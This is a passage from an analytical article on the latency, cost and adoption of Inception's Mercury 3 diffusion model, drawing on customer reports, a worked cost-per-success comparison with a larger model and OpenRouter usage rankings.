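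Inception gives new customers 100 million free tokens, enough to run this job nearly 100 times if cached tokens count in full. A developer can therefore measure cost and waiting time on real work before paying.

### Where people are waiting

Constantin points out that speed is most valuable when an agent or a coding tool has to call the model repeatedly. It also matters in conversation, because people notice a pause of even half a second. Several customers have reported their own figures for Mercury's performance in such uses, but Inception or its hosting partner Baseten chose all of these customers.

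OpenCall makes agents that answer telephone calls. Its chief executive, Oliver Silverstein, said in Inception's September announcement that switching to an earlier Mercury model cut the median response time from 0.4 seconds to under 0.2, and the 99th-percentile time from several minutes to one second. The second improvement probably matters more to callers, since a delay of 0.4 seconds is tolerable but one of several minutes means a lost call. Diffusion probably had little to do with that improvement. No current model needs minutes to write a sentence of conversation, so queues or faults at the previous provider more likely caused the long delays.

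Inception puts OpenCall's median response time at close to 170 milliseconds. The replies must be short, because even a model running at 1,068 tokens per second could write only about 180 tokens in that time if it started immediately. OpenCall may also get better service than ordinary customers. Baseten says it has set aside Blackwell chips for voice and other urgent work, with a target median response time of 150 to 250 milliseconds. Developers who use the public service will probably wait longer, since Vercel recorded longer waits there for the first token.

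The most detailed report on Mercury 3 itself comes from Octen, which provides search for devices such as smart glasses. Its founder, Kuan Zou, reported median times of 0.9 seconds for generation and 2.2 seconds for the whole response. The search took about 0.08 seconds, so more than a second went on something else, perhaps the network or the glasses. If generation took four times as long, the whole response would take about 4.9 seconds, just under the five seconds at which Zou says an answer "feels broken". If it took eight times as long, the total would be 8.5 seconds. If the four- to eightfold speed advantage in Inception's comparison holds for Octen's requests, it could determine whether the product is pleasant to use.

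RevisionDojo reports that hints, marked answers and definitions now reach students in about a second. If the first token takes half a second, Mercury 3 can write roughly 500 tokens of reasoning and answer in the remaining half, compared with about 110 for a model running at Haiku's 219 tokens per second. RevisionDojo gave no figure for its previous model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Lorikeet said Mercury 3 had lower latency than other models in its customer-support agents, but published no times.

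Augment Code, which makes a coding agent, used Mercury 2 for context compaction. When a long coding session becomes too large for the agent to handle efficiently, the system condenses it into a summary of the decisions made, the files changed, the problems still open and the next steps. Moving this work to Mercury 2 cut the time from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90 percent. Baseten says the step became "fast enough to be invisible", which is an overstatement unless the programmer has something else to do during those 27 seconds.

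Augment had previously used a frontier model for compaction, so its savings came partly from moving to a small model. Luna or Haiku would also have cut the bill sharply, and the result doesn't show how much of the speedup came from diffusion. More generally, it shows that one product can use several models. Baseten suggests that a system might need Claude to work out what the user wants, while a cheaper, faster model does the routing, searching and summarising.

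According to Inception, a single search query can lead to dozens of model calls to plan the search, rewrite the query, rank the results, summarise the sources and check the answer. A search service can run some of these at the same time, such as the summaries of separate documents, which shortens the wait whichever model it uses. Mercury's speed helps most with calls that must run one after another.

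### Where speed matters less

A buyer with a long, difficult task first needs a model that can do it. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume, well-defined work and Opus 5.5 for complex coding or knowledge work. The same advice makes sense for Mercury 3, which Inception compares with Haiku.

The 30-call job would cost about 40 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly ten times as much as on Mercury 3 at the standard price. Suppose that the task is hard, that Sol succeeds in 60 percent of attempts and Mercury 3 in 10 percent, and that a person spends two minutes checking each result at 50 cents a minute. (The success rates are made up for illustration.) The cost of each success is then

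Mercury 3: ($0.04 + $1.00) ÷ 0.10 = $10.40

Sol: ($0.40 + $1.00) ÷ 0.60 = $2.33

The weaker model is more than four times as expensive, almost entirely because someone has to check ten attempts to find one that worked. If checking were free, Mercury 3 would cost about 42 cents per success and Sol about 67. A fast, cheap model can therefore be a good choice for hard problems when a computer can check the answer, such as by running a program's tests. The agent can then use the time it saves to try again. This doesn't work when the success rate is close to zero, as it was for Mercury 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

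### How much people use it

On 22 October, three days after the launch, OpenRouter listed Mercury 3 at 85 billion tokens, Mercury 2.5 at 39 billion and Mercury 2 at 5.5 billion. Developers on the platform evidently moved to the new model quickly, or at least tried it. But even if all 85 billion had been output tokens, they would have cost less than $30,000 at the launch price, and most were probably cheaper input tokens.

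In a weekly ranking that OpenRouter published in November, GLM-5.3 Flash was fourth with 12.1 trillion tokens and GPT-6 Luna was sixth with 7.1 trillion. Mercury 3 was not in the top ten, where the lowest total was 4.4 trillion. Haiku 5.5 was also missing, so even a well-known model can fall short of that total.

These totals cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out customers who use Inception's own service or pay for dedicated capacity, probably including many of its largest. In September Inception said total usage had grown more than tenfold since the launch of Mercury 2 and dozens of large companies were using its models in production. It gave no absolute usage figure and has published no usage numbers for Mercury 3.
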